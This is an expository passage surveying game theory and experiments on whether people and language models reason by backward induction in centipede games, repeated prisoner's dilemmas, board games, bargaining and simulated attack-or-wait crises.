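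In the last town the store has nobody left to deter, so it accepts the rival. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the 19th town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals enter and the store makes 40. Selten could find no mistake in this reasoning, but thought that a sensible manager would fight the early rivals to scare off the others. The store would make 81 if it fought the first two rivals, the next 15 stayed out, and it accepted the last three. A state that faces a series of possible challengers has a similar problem.

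In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a small doubt can make deterrence rational. Suppose the rivals think the store might be tough, meaning it would fight every rival regardless of the cost. A rival makes 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the store accepts it, and 0 if it enters and the store fights, so it stays out if the chance of a fight is at least 50%. An ordinary store never fights in the last town, so the last rival stays out only if it thinks the store is at least 50% likely to be tough.

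With two towns left, an ordinary store has a reason to fight, because the last rival might then think it is tough. But if it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that a rival who has seen a fight puts the chance that the store is tough at exactly one half. The chance of a fight is then twice the chance that the store is tough, so the rival in the 19th town stays out if the chance of a tough store is at least a quarter. With three towns left, the threshold is one eighth, and it halves again with each additional town.

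With ten towns left, the threshold is below one in a thousand. If the rivals think there is a one in a thousand chance that the store is tough, none of them enters the first 11 towns. An ordinary store can then expect to make 73 in total instead of 40, almost entirely because its rivals see that small chance that it is tough.

All four economists then applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Backward induction predicts defection throughout if everyone knows which round is the last. But suppose each player thinks the other might be following tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A selfish player then benefits from behaving like a tit for tat player until near the end, because defecting early would reveal that it is selfish.

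The players in these models still reason backward from the last round, but they no longer know exactly who they are playing against. Someone who expects AI agents to reason by backward induction can accept these models, but this uncertainty makes the agents' behaviour much harder to predict. A one-in-a-thousand doubt about the store changes what happens in most of the towns, and what the rivals suspect matters as much as how strongly they suspect it. If they instead suspected that the store might always accept entry, they would all enter. To forecast how AI agents would behave in a long dispute, one would have to know what unusual kinds of opponent they consider possible.

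### What people do

People often depart from backward induction in experiments. They may be unable to work out the solution, or they may work it out but doubt that the other player will follow it. Greater ability would let AI agents work out the solution, but it would not remove any doubt about whether the other player will follow it.

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey had pairs of people play for a pile of money that started at $0.50 and doubled with each pass. Only about 5% of first movers took the money immediately. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a model like the one for the chain store, in which a minority of players are altruists who like to pass, and selfish players pass early on because they might be facing an altruist.

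Altruism can't be the whole explanation, because people also depart from backward induction when passing does not increase the total payoff. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* found that players often failed to choose the equilibrium even though the equilibrium split was also the fair one.

*Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) reports an experiment in which 120 students played 900 games with three decisions each. Half of the games had a growing total payoff and half had a constant one. The students chose their own moves and predicted the other player's, earning points for accurate predictions. In both versions, the share of players whose choices were best replies to their own stated beliefs was not significantly below 80%. But after seeing the first mover pass, second movers rarely believed both that the first mover was rational and that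 the first mover considered them rational too. Binmore and the other critics had this reaction in mind, although many of Wang's students doubted each other from the start.

Two groups of economists have tested the centipede game on chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that when highly ranked players played each other, 69% stopped at the first move, as backward induction predicts, and every grandmaster did. In a laboratory, students facing chess players reached this outcome about ten times as often as students facing each other, presumably because they had better reason to expect their opponent to stop, not because they were better at the calculation.

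In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found almost the opposite. Their chess players, also world class, behaved like students and almost never stopped at the first move. The same players then tried a game in which two people take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If they can add anything from 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 can guarantee a win, and so can one who brings it to 80, 70, and so on down to 10. This game also takes backward induction, but a player who has found the solution does not have to trust the opponent to be rational. Many of the chess players solved it, but how well they did was not systematically related to what they chose in the centipede game.

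The two studies contradict each other on how chess players play the centipede game, and it isn't clear why. More usefully, both show that a player's choice in the game is a poor measure of whether the player can reason backward. Levitt and colleagues showed this by testing that ability separately, and Palacios-Huerta and Volij did so by changing the opponent.

There is also good evidence that people fail to look ahead. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) studied two players who made alternating offers over three rounds. They had $5 to divide in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. Whoever proposes in the third round can keep almost all of the $1.25, so the second proposer has to offer that much and keeps the other $1.25. The first proposer therefore needs to offer only about $1.25, but the average first offer was $2.11.

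Johnson and colleagues hid the amounts on a computer screen and recorded which ones people looked up. Someone reasoning backward would need the amount for the third round, but the searches showed limited lookahead. Fairness could not explain the high offers, because people offered only a little less when they knew they were bargaining with a computer program. With some training, people quickly learned to reason backward. When they then bargained with untrained people, who would not necessarily accept an equilibrium offer, offers settled about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

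Higher stakes do not eliminate the problem. *High-stakes failures of backward induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,071 rounds of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked with multiples of 5 up to 100. Each may spin a second time and add the result, but anyone who goes over 100 is out. The highest remaining score wins a place in a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. By backward induction, the first contestant should spin again on any score below 70, and the second should spin again on any score below 60 if already ahead of the first.

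Most of these decisions are easy. On the difficult ones, where the first spin was close to the threshold, first contestants chose correctly 72.9% of the time and second contestants 79.5%. First contestants erred almost entirely by stopping too soon. They should have spun again in 49.1% of the difficult cases but did so in only 23.3%. At recent prize levels, stopping on 60 reduced a first contestant's expected winnings by $1,189.

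Stopping on 60 would make sense if only one opponent were left to beat. Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimated that about 41% of contestants were shallow reasoners, who look only a step or two ahead and so played as though this were true. Other explanations fitted less well. Expecting later contestants to make mistakes is a reason to stop sooner, but a model that allowed for this left most of the first contestants' error unexplained. A reluctance to knock oneself out would explain the first contestants' choices, but including it made predictions for the second contestants worse. The estimated share of shallow reasoners fell from 65% in the earliest episodes to 18% in the latest, but this improvement took four decades, during which contestants could watch others play on television.

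### Whether competition favours backward induction

AI agents could improve much faster than game show contestants, through training or because people replace agents that do badly. But which strategies competition favours depends on what the other agents do. For example, more successful strategies might spread through a population of agents that play the centipede game above, taking each role half the time. If all of them pass until decision 4, they average 4.5. An agent that stopped at the first opportunity would average only 3 against them, so backward induction would not spread.

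However, an agent does better if it stops slightly earlier than everyone else. An agent that stops at decision 3 when it plays A averages 5 in this population, so its strategy spreads until the average is 3.5. Agents that also stop at decision 2 when they play B can then get 4, and once these have taken over, agents that also stop at decision 1 when they play A do better than them. Eventually everyone stops immediately, and the average falls to 1.5. Competition can therefore lead to backward induction even though everyone ends up worse off.

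An evolutionary model by David Rand and Martin Nowak ended in this way when selection was strong. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) found that this does not happen if agents make errors when they reason about each other. The researchers simulated a six-move centipede game with a doubling pile, in which agents differed in how many steps they reasoned and in whether their errors tended towards stopping early or late. They set the error rate by fitting the model to data from human experiments.

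The strategy of always stopping at the first opportunity never took over. With the higher of two estimated error rates and strong selection, the most successful agents reasoned one step ahead and tended to expect the game to last. With the lower rate, reasoning two steps ahead was most common. Deeper reasoning did not help, even though the model imposed no penalty for thinking, because each additional step could add another error and magnify the earlier ones.

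AI agents might make fewer such errors than people, which would bring them closer to Rand and Nowak's result. The centipede game also gives agents an unusually strong reason to keep passing, because the pile doubles each time. In crisis bargaining, the two sides gain from trust only by avoiding the losses from fighting, because the good they are bargaining over does not grow. Saponara and colleagues' result therefore gives reason to doubt that competition always produces backward induction, but it is weak evidence that competition would fail to produce it among AI agents in a crisis.

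Training could also lead an agent away from backward induction. If developers reward an agent for its results, it learns whatever works against the opponents it meets in training. Against opponents that usually pass, it would learn to pass for a while, and it might keep doing so against other opponents. A defender of backward induction can reply that developers would train agents for serious disputes against strong opponents, since training against weak ones would leave the agents open to exploitation.

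A program that solves games would help with the calculation, but someone has to specify the game. In the earlier example where only B knew its cost of war, a solver could instantly find how likely the higher cost has to be before A should risk the larger demand, but it could not find the actual probability without evidence about B. A solver may be more useful to two agents that know they are both using it on the same description of the game. They would have better grounds for predicting each other than most human opponents do, although each would still have to expect the other to act on the answer.

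### A proof that AI agents reach equilibrium

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proved that AI agents playing the same game repeatedly will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, without special training, under two conditions. The agents must learn to predict their opponents from past play, and their choices must eventually become nearly optimal given those predictions.

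Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that players always choose the best reply to everything they believe. Language models choose partly at random, so Kang used a weaker assumption. The agent draws one guess about its opponent's strategy, with likelier strategies more likely to come up, and plays a best reply to that guess. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two such guesses would differ. If the agent considers one strategy 90% likely and another 10% likely, it loses at most 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it loses at most about 0.02. The loss disappears as the agent learns.

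The agent can only learn what it considers possible, so the proof requires that its initial beliefs not rule out anything the opponent might do. For agents that guess in this way, Kang also assumed that the opponent's true strategy is on a finite list of candidates, and that play eventually distinguishes it from any candidate that calls for a different reply. The proof also assumes that the agents see all of each other's moves, and it excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. These conditions are reasonable for a repeated pricing game with a few familiar strategies, but they are harder to meet in a dispute with a new kind of opponent.

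Kang tested the theory with copies of one small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games that each lasted at least 200 rounds. One procedure asked the model for a move, and another asked it to predict the opponent's next move before choosing. In the third, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, then software simulated the possible replies and chose the best. By the last rounds, almost every combination of game and procedure had reached some equilibrium. The third procedure maintained a particular cooperative equilibrium at least 99.5% of the time, while the other two never did.

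The agents had a lot of help with this. Their instructions told them to strongly expect the opponent to follow the cooperative strategy, and the software looked ahead for them. When they also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, agents using the full procedure followed the cooperative path 73% to 79% of the time, depending on the game.

Even with its assumptions granted, Kang's theorem does not show that AI agents would reason by backward induction. The game in the proof goes on forever, so it has no last round from which to reason back. The agents also come close to a Nash equilibrium only along the path that play actually takes, and such an equilibrium can rest on empty threats, as in the one-offer game. (Agents that can commit themselves in advance give further reasons to doubt that Nash equilibrium is the right prediction.)

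Kang proved separately that agents that predict only the opponent's next move and choose the best immediate reply will reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, so convergence is not evidence of foresight either. All of these agents also need time to learn, while two sides in a crisis may have only one chance to get it right.

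## Tests of language models in games with a known end

The second view is that language models can describe backward induction fluently but do not reliably carry it out. Researchers can test this by having models play a game with a known last move.

The choices are hard to interpret because a model can depart from backward induction for two different reasons. It may be unable to work out the solution, or may work it out and fail to use it. Alternatively, it may be able to find and follow the solution but tend to do something else, perhaps because its training has made it cooperative. (Its predictions about the other player also matter, as they do for people.) The difference between inability and disposition is important for forecasting because inability should become less common as models improve, but developers can train a disposition into or out of a model at any level of ability.

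### Cooperation in the last round

The simplest test is whether a model stops cooperating once the other player can no longer respond. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports this test on 25 models from seven developers. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The prompt listed all earlier moves and stated that there would be ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection in every round.

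Affonso measured how often the models cooperated in each round, averaging over the prisoner's dilemma and several similar games. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

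Each of these patterns has more than one explanation, so they don't establish that GPT-5 Nano is the best of these models at reasoning backward and Claude Opus 4.6 the worst.

Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10, the last round. Defecting there takes only the first step of backward induction, which is to notice that nobody can retaliate afterward. The other nine steps extend defection back to round 1, but Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated 54% of the time in round 9.

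That need not be a mistake. Against an opponent that plays tit for tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, the most possible. Cooperating throughout earns 30, as does defecting in the last two rounds, and defecting throughout earns only 14. Tit for tat was one of the 13 programs that Affonso used as opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. In the reputation models of the 1980s, merely suspecting that the opponent plays this way can be reason enough to cooperate in the early rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's choices therefore fit an agent that reasons well about an opponent whose strategy it doesn't know, but they fit equally well an agent that has simply learned that people defect in the last round.

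GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as backward induction prescribes. An agent with no foresight would do the same if it treated each round as a separate game, and Affonso interprets the result this way. Even after its opponent cooperated, the model cooperated in the next round only 2.1% of the time. Against tit for tat, that policy earns less than half of the available points.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of 72 games. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, which is close to tit for tat. Its rate of cooperation fell from 100% in round 1, probably mostly because it played only against simple programs, some of which defect often or always. The rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, where the induction is easiest.

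Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning includes references to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso also allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices. Both explanations concern the models' disposition. Inability is much less likely, because the older GPT-4.1 defected in almost every last round, so the step cannot be very hard.

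The differences between generations of models also suggest that cooperation reflects disposition. The overall cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If models cooperated because they could not reason well enough to defect, cooperation should have fallen in both families.

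Reasoning before answering had little effect on how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without. But reasoning improved both models' scores on a group of games that test strategic depth. The group included centipede games with 6 and 10 decisions, but the paper gives only a combined score.

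Affonso's results for the most advanced models are less precise than those for the smaller ones. The advanced models played each game only once against each opponent, with reasoning switched off.

Weaker models are more plausibly unable to reason by backward induction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each received 20 tokens in every round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but brought the group 1.6. A selfish player does best by keeping every token in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round too.

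When people play this game for ten rounds, they typically contribute about half their tokens at first and then less and less. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions from Qwen models of every size stayed level or rose.

Teo then gave the models different information about the end of the game. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game would continue with a stated probability than when it had a fixed end. The smaller models showed no such difference. But when the prompt announced the last round, even the largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings Teo tried. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate finite games with less cooperation and applied this association without reasoning from its position in the game.

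This is a good explanation of why the model responded to a fixed end but not to the last round itself. However, the model's disposition may also have played a part. Versions of Qwen 2.5 with instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, started with higher contributions than versions without it. A model may keep contributing in the last round because it does not see the advantage of stopping, or because its training has made it generous. Teo suggests that the last-round defection in Affonso's study may be an ability that appears only in larger models. That would explain why Gemini 3 Pro defects, but not why Claude Opus 4.6 keeps cooperating.

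### The centipede game

The centipede game tests more of the induction, because a player has a reason to stop at the first decision only if it predicts what would happen at later ones. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models two versions of the game, each with six decisions. The pile starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each time a player passes. Whoever takes it gets three quarters, and the other player gets the rest. If the second player passes at the last decision, both get nothing in one version and split the pile equally in the other. In both versions, a first player who reasons by backward induction would take the pile at once.

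The researchers presented each decision separately and recorded the probability that the model would take the pile. They switched reasoning off and looked only at the first word-fragment of the answer. The experiment therefore measures something like a first impulse and gives little evidence of what the models could work out if allowed to reason.

Three of the smaller models, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, played closest to what backward induction predicts, almost always taking the pile at most decision points. But a simple habit of taking whatever is on offer would produce the same choices, and at least two of these models apparently did not understand the game very well. On a comprehension test that the researchers had written for human participants, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had success rates below 23%, while most of the other models scored above 97%.

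GPT-5.1 did not fail the test, yet it never took the pile in the version with an equal split. At the last decision, the second player can take 180 points or pass and accept an equal share worth less. No decision follows, so a failure to look ahead cannot explain why GPT-5.1 passed there. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pile from the third decision onward. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the earlier model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

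The same researchers also showed each model a set of choices that a real person had made when dividing points with somebody else, and told the model to act on the same preferences. The more generous the person, the less likely the models were to take the pile. The one exception was the last decision in the version where passing leaves both players with nothing, so even a generous player has no reason to pass. The models evidently understood how preferences should affect play, and a few lines of text were enough to change how cooperative they were. An agent's developer or user could add similar text before a negotiation.

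### Looking ahead in board games

A cooperative disposition is unlikely to explain bad play in a board game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The players have no joint payoff to protect and, as in the chess players' race to 100, no need to trust their opponent. Board games are therefore a better test of ability, although most of them require looking much further ahead than a simple model of a crisis does.

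Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, built a test platform called PlyBench and used it to study tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Smaller models made more mistakes, and most of them chose a losing or otherwise inferior move in tic-tac-toe 4 to 12 times out of 100. (In Nim, players remove objects from piles, and a player who knows the right arithmetic rule can find the best move without looking ahead.)

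Connect Four was much harder. The three leading models won every game against an opponent that moved at random, but lost every game to a program that chose its moves by simulating 5,000 continuations. Each model played this program only ten times, but the losses were not close. With perfect play a game lasts 41 moves, at least 20 by each player, and the models lost after making about 10 moves on average.

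Rada and Lisý disguised the rules of tic-tac-toe to check whether models play it well only because they remember it. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can fill a three-by-three grid in which every line adds up to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number, making the winning total 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still made the best move 99.1% of the time, although it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. GPT-5 Nano fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 90.1% to 77.9%. Memory may have helped these two, but some models can look ahead in a small game that they do not appear to recognise.

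A model can choose good moves without looking ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how models use the future moves they write about. They held a tournament of four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns, where players can place a piece on any empty square. They chose this game partly because it is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to rely on remembered games.

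All 27 models in the tournament wrote out some reasoning before each move, but the full text was available for only 14. For the others, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only summaries or nothing was available. Chen and colleagues had 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree showing details such as which moves the model had considered and which replies it had expected. A person did the same for 140 of the traces, and in 98.6% of cases agreed with GPT-5 on how far ahead the model had looked.

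Each language model looked 1.0 to 3.5 moves ahead on average. Earlier research had put human players at four to six. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from fitting a model to people's choices, not from what they wrote. Language models that considered more alternatives for their own next move tended to win more often. Once Chen and colleagues allowed for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often they won.

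The next question was whether the deeper moves in a trace affected the model's choice. Suppose a trace includes two possible moves. One gives the model three pieces in a row but allows a reply, also in the trace, that would put the opponent in a winning position. The other looks weaker but is safe. A player who used the whole tree would choose the safe move, while one who judged only the position right after its own move would choose three in a row.

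Chen and colleagues wrote a formula that scores any position from features such as unblocked pairs, threes in a row and closeness to the centre. They used it to predict each model's moves in two ways. The full-tree method scored the position at the end of every line of play in the trace and applied backward induction from there. The myopic method scored only the positions right after each of the model's candidate moves. For each method, they adjusted the formula's weights to predict the actual moves as well as possible.

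The myopic method predicted moves better than the full-tree method for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one method predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture that could give the deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best weight was close to zero for every model. Earlier work had found that the full-tree method predicted people's moves better.

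The result might have depended on the scoring formula, so the analysis was repeated with a more general one. The myopic method still performed best for every model, but the best weight on deeper positions was above zero for three of them, reaching 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort. Some models may therefore use a little of their deeper search.

Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning traces of three models and had each model choose again from the edited version. Cutting the final statement of the decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. Cutting everything else about the chosen move as well changed it 32% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, so the written reasoning affected the choice. Putting back only the paragraphs that mentioned the model's own next move reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also putting back the opponent's expected replies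 reduced it to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

This supports the conclusion that the models were shallow reasoners but doesn't quite prove it. A paragraph that mentions only the next move may still include a judgment the model reached by looking further ahead, such as a remark that the move is strong. The model could then repeat its original choice after losing the deeper analysis, because the paragraph still contained the result of that analysis. The statistical comparison does not have this problem, and the two kinds of evidence are stronger together than either alone.

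It is also possible that ignoring deep search is sensible for these models. If a model often misjudges the board three or four moves ahead, it may do better by relying on the next position, which it can predict correctly. In the evolutionary model of the centipede game, errors likewise meant that deeper reasoning brought no advantage. If this explanation is right, models that made fewer errors would have more reason to act on what they foresee.

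### Predicting the other player and acting on it

A two-step game such as the one-offer game needs much less search than four-in-a-row, but a player must predict the other player correctly and use that prediction to choose. Economists often study this with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player makes some naive choice, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to that, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Level-k reasoning starts from a naive choice rather than from the last decision, as backward induction does, but both require a player to work through several predictions in order.

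Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice. In one game, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for choosing exactly 1 less. A naive player picks 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, which earns 92 points, and the best reply to 68 is 66. The chain reaches 50 at level 10. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers used in a well-known experiment so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

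They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four games of this kind. When the prompt described how many steps ahead the opponent was thinking, the first three models gave exactly the right answer 71% to 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 41% to 54% of the time, but it was within one step of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It computed the individual replies correctly but usually stopped one step too early.

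The models' actions also matched their written predictions at almost every level. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the second view, which holds that models only describe the reasoning. At least in short, clearly stated games, these four models could follow a chain of up to ten steps and act on the result.

The models had more trouble when they had to infer the opponent's level from a record of 30 past moves. They still found the right answer at least 80% of the time in the game with numbers from 50 to 70, but only 0.5% to 2.5% of the time in a game where two players each demand part of 20 points.

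This second game is a simple form of bargaining, so the failure would be worrying for a crisis, but the scoring may exaggerate it. Zhang and Sarkar added random variation to the opponent's past moves. Under their formula, an opponent whose usual demand was 17 would make that demand only about 45% of the time and otherwise mostly ask for less. If the two demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing. To get the highest average payoff, a player should therefore demand about 13. Zhang and Sarkar counted only 16 as correct, because it is the best reply to exactly 17, so a model that responded sensibly to the whole record would have scored zero.

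*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) provides stronger evidence of a gap between prediction and action. The researchers had three open models play repeated games with two possible moves against an opponent that chose each move with a fixed probability. A player could estimate this probability from the history and choose the better reply. The researchers trained a simple statistical tool to read the estimate from the model's internal activity at the moment of choice, and compared the model's choice with the best reply to that estimate.

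Acting on the decoded estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. The model got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible result, so it had most of the information it needed but did not use it well. The models also made poor use of the estimates they gave when asked in words, and adding the decoded estimates to the prompt did not reliably raise payoffs. Part of the problem was that the models tended to favour one of the letters that labelled the moves, whichever move it stood for.

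This is a kind of inability, since a preference for a letter is hardly a considered choice. It may not carry over to the agents that people would trust with a dispute. The prompt told the models to answer with only a single letter, whereas Zhang and Sarkar let models reason first where they could, and found that predictions and actions agreed. The two studies also used different models, so reasoning may not explain the different results.

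### How much lookahead a crisis needs

Most of the predictions of war examined earlier require a side to foresee only one or two later decisions. The Connect Four results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could solve the one-offer game, or see that a rising rival would make larger demands in the next period. A leading model with time to reason can probably look far enough ahead in games this short, but long alternating-offer bargaining can require much more foresight.

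A real dispute is also harder than these games because an agent has to work out the possible moves and payoffs itself while judging what its opponent wants. Sobotka and colleagues found that models have difficulty combining inferences even in simple games. When one comparison was enough to tell which of two types of opponent a model faced, the larger models' internal activity indicated the right type more than 75% of the time. When the opponent behaved differently in two kinds of round and the model had to keep track of both, accuracy fell below 65%, where chance was 50%. An agent that can solve a game described to it may still act like a shallow reasoner when it has to work out the moves and payoffs itself.

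Newer, stronger models than those in these experiments may have less trouble with backward induction. Their dispositions are harder to predict, given how much GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 differed. Researchers could learn more by giving a model the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with reasoning switched on, telling it that its opponent is a program that always defects in the last round, and asking it in a separate conversation which move earns the most points in that round. If the model answered correctly and still cooperated in round 10, neither an inability to work out the best move nor a hope that its opponent would cooperate could explain its choice.

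## Language models in bargaining and simulated crises

An agent in a crisis has to look ahead, but it also has to decide how much to demand, which threats to believe and when to settle. Several experiments have language models play games that require these decisions, some of which closely resemble crisis bargaining models. As in simpler games, a language model's choices alone do not show why it made them, so it helps to compare both its choices and its reasoning with the theory.

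### Attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin had two copies of the same model choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The first attack ended the game. The best outcome for each agent was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the prompt mentioned this limit in only one condition. Chupilkin ran 20 games per condition with each of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

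When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65% of the 80 games ended in war, compared with all 80 when they knew it would last exactly ten periods.

This looks like unravelling. In period 10, attacking is better whatever the other side does. If only the final outcome counts, an agent that expects an attack in period 10 does better by attacking in period 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1.

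Two agents that both reasoned backward to the start would have attacked together in period 1. The timing of the wars only partly fits this. Sixty of the 80 wars began in period 1. The average war came after 1.7 peaceful periods, so the other 20 began after nearly seven on average. In 28 games, only one side attacked while the other, a copy of the same model with the same instructions, was still waiting.

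However, full backward induction requires an attack in period 1 only under one reading of the rules. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes for the models without giving numbers, so that the results would not depend on particular payoffs. The prompt also left open whether payoffs add up across periods. Suppose they do, and the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. In period 9, attacking a peaceful opponent brings 4 and ends the game. If both sides wait, each gets 3, plus 2 from the mutual attack in period 10, for 5 in total. Each side would then rather wait if it expects the other to wait, and attack if it expects an attack. With these numbers, a subgame perfect equilibrium can end in a joint attack in any of the ten periods. Some of the late wars may therefore reflect a different reading of the game rather than a failure to reason backward.

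The result is harder to interpret because war was already common in the baseline. Without a known end, GPT-5 went to war in 95% of its games, Gemini in 90% and GPT-5 Mini in 75%, so a known end could add few wars. Claude Sonnet went from no wars to 20 in 20 games, which accounts for 20 of the 28 additional wars. In the baseline, GPT-5 said it attacked to rule out the worst outcome, which had nothing to do with the last period. An agent that attacks out of caution makes the same opening move as one that reasons back from period 10.

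Knowing the end raised the number of wars that began in period 1 from 51 in the baseline to 60, and the number that began later, after a spell of peace, from 1 to 20. Chupilkin concludes that the known end often brought conflict forward, but all except one of the baseline wars had also begun in period 1, and the larger increase was in later wars.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence of backward induction than the timing of their attacks. Gemini, for example, wrote that it would use backward induction, worked from period 10 to period 1, and concluded that attacking at once was the only subgame perfect strategy. Chupilkin classified the reasoning by looking for recurring phrases, and counted 27.3% of entries as backward induction when the end was known, against 1.2% in the baseline. The share could be this low even though every game with a known end led to war, because each agent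 wrote an entry in every period and games that stayed peaceful for longer produced most of the entries. Games that ended at once supplied only about 28%, so the share doesn't show whether nearly all of the immediate attackers reasoned backward or far fewer did.

Chupilkin also let the agents send non-binding public messages in games with an unknown end, and war fell from 65% to 42.5% of games. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. No condition combined messages with a known end, which would have been a harder test because an agent that expects an attack in the last period has little reason to believe a promise of peace.

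### Making and refusing offers

The ultimatum game is the one-offer game in which war leaves both sides with nothing. By backward induction, the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers as little as possible. People typically offer about 40% of the total and often refuse offers below 20%.

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models in both roles, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The table shows the average share each model offered and its average stated minimum for accepting an offer, both in percent.

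| Model | Share offered | Minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Every model came closer to the equilibrium as a responder than as a proposer. A responder only has to compare its share with getting nothing, while a proposer has to predict whether the responder will accept. All six models offered more on average than the least they would have accepted themselves. They may have been generous, or they may have expected the other player to demand more than they would.

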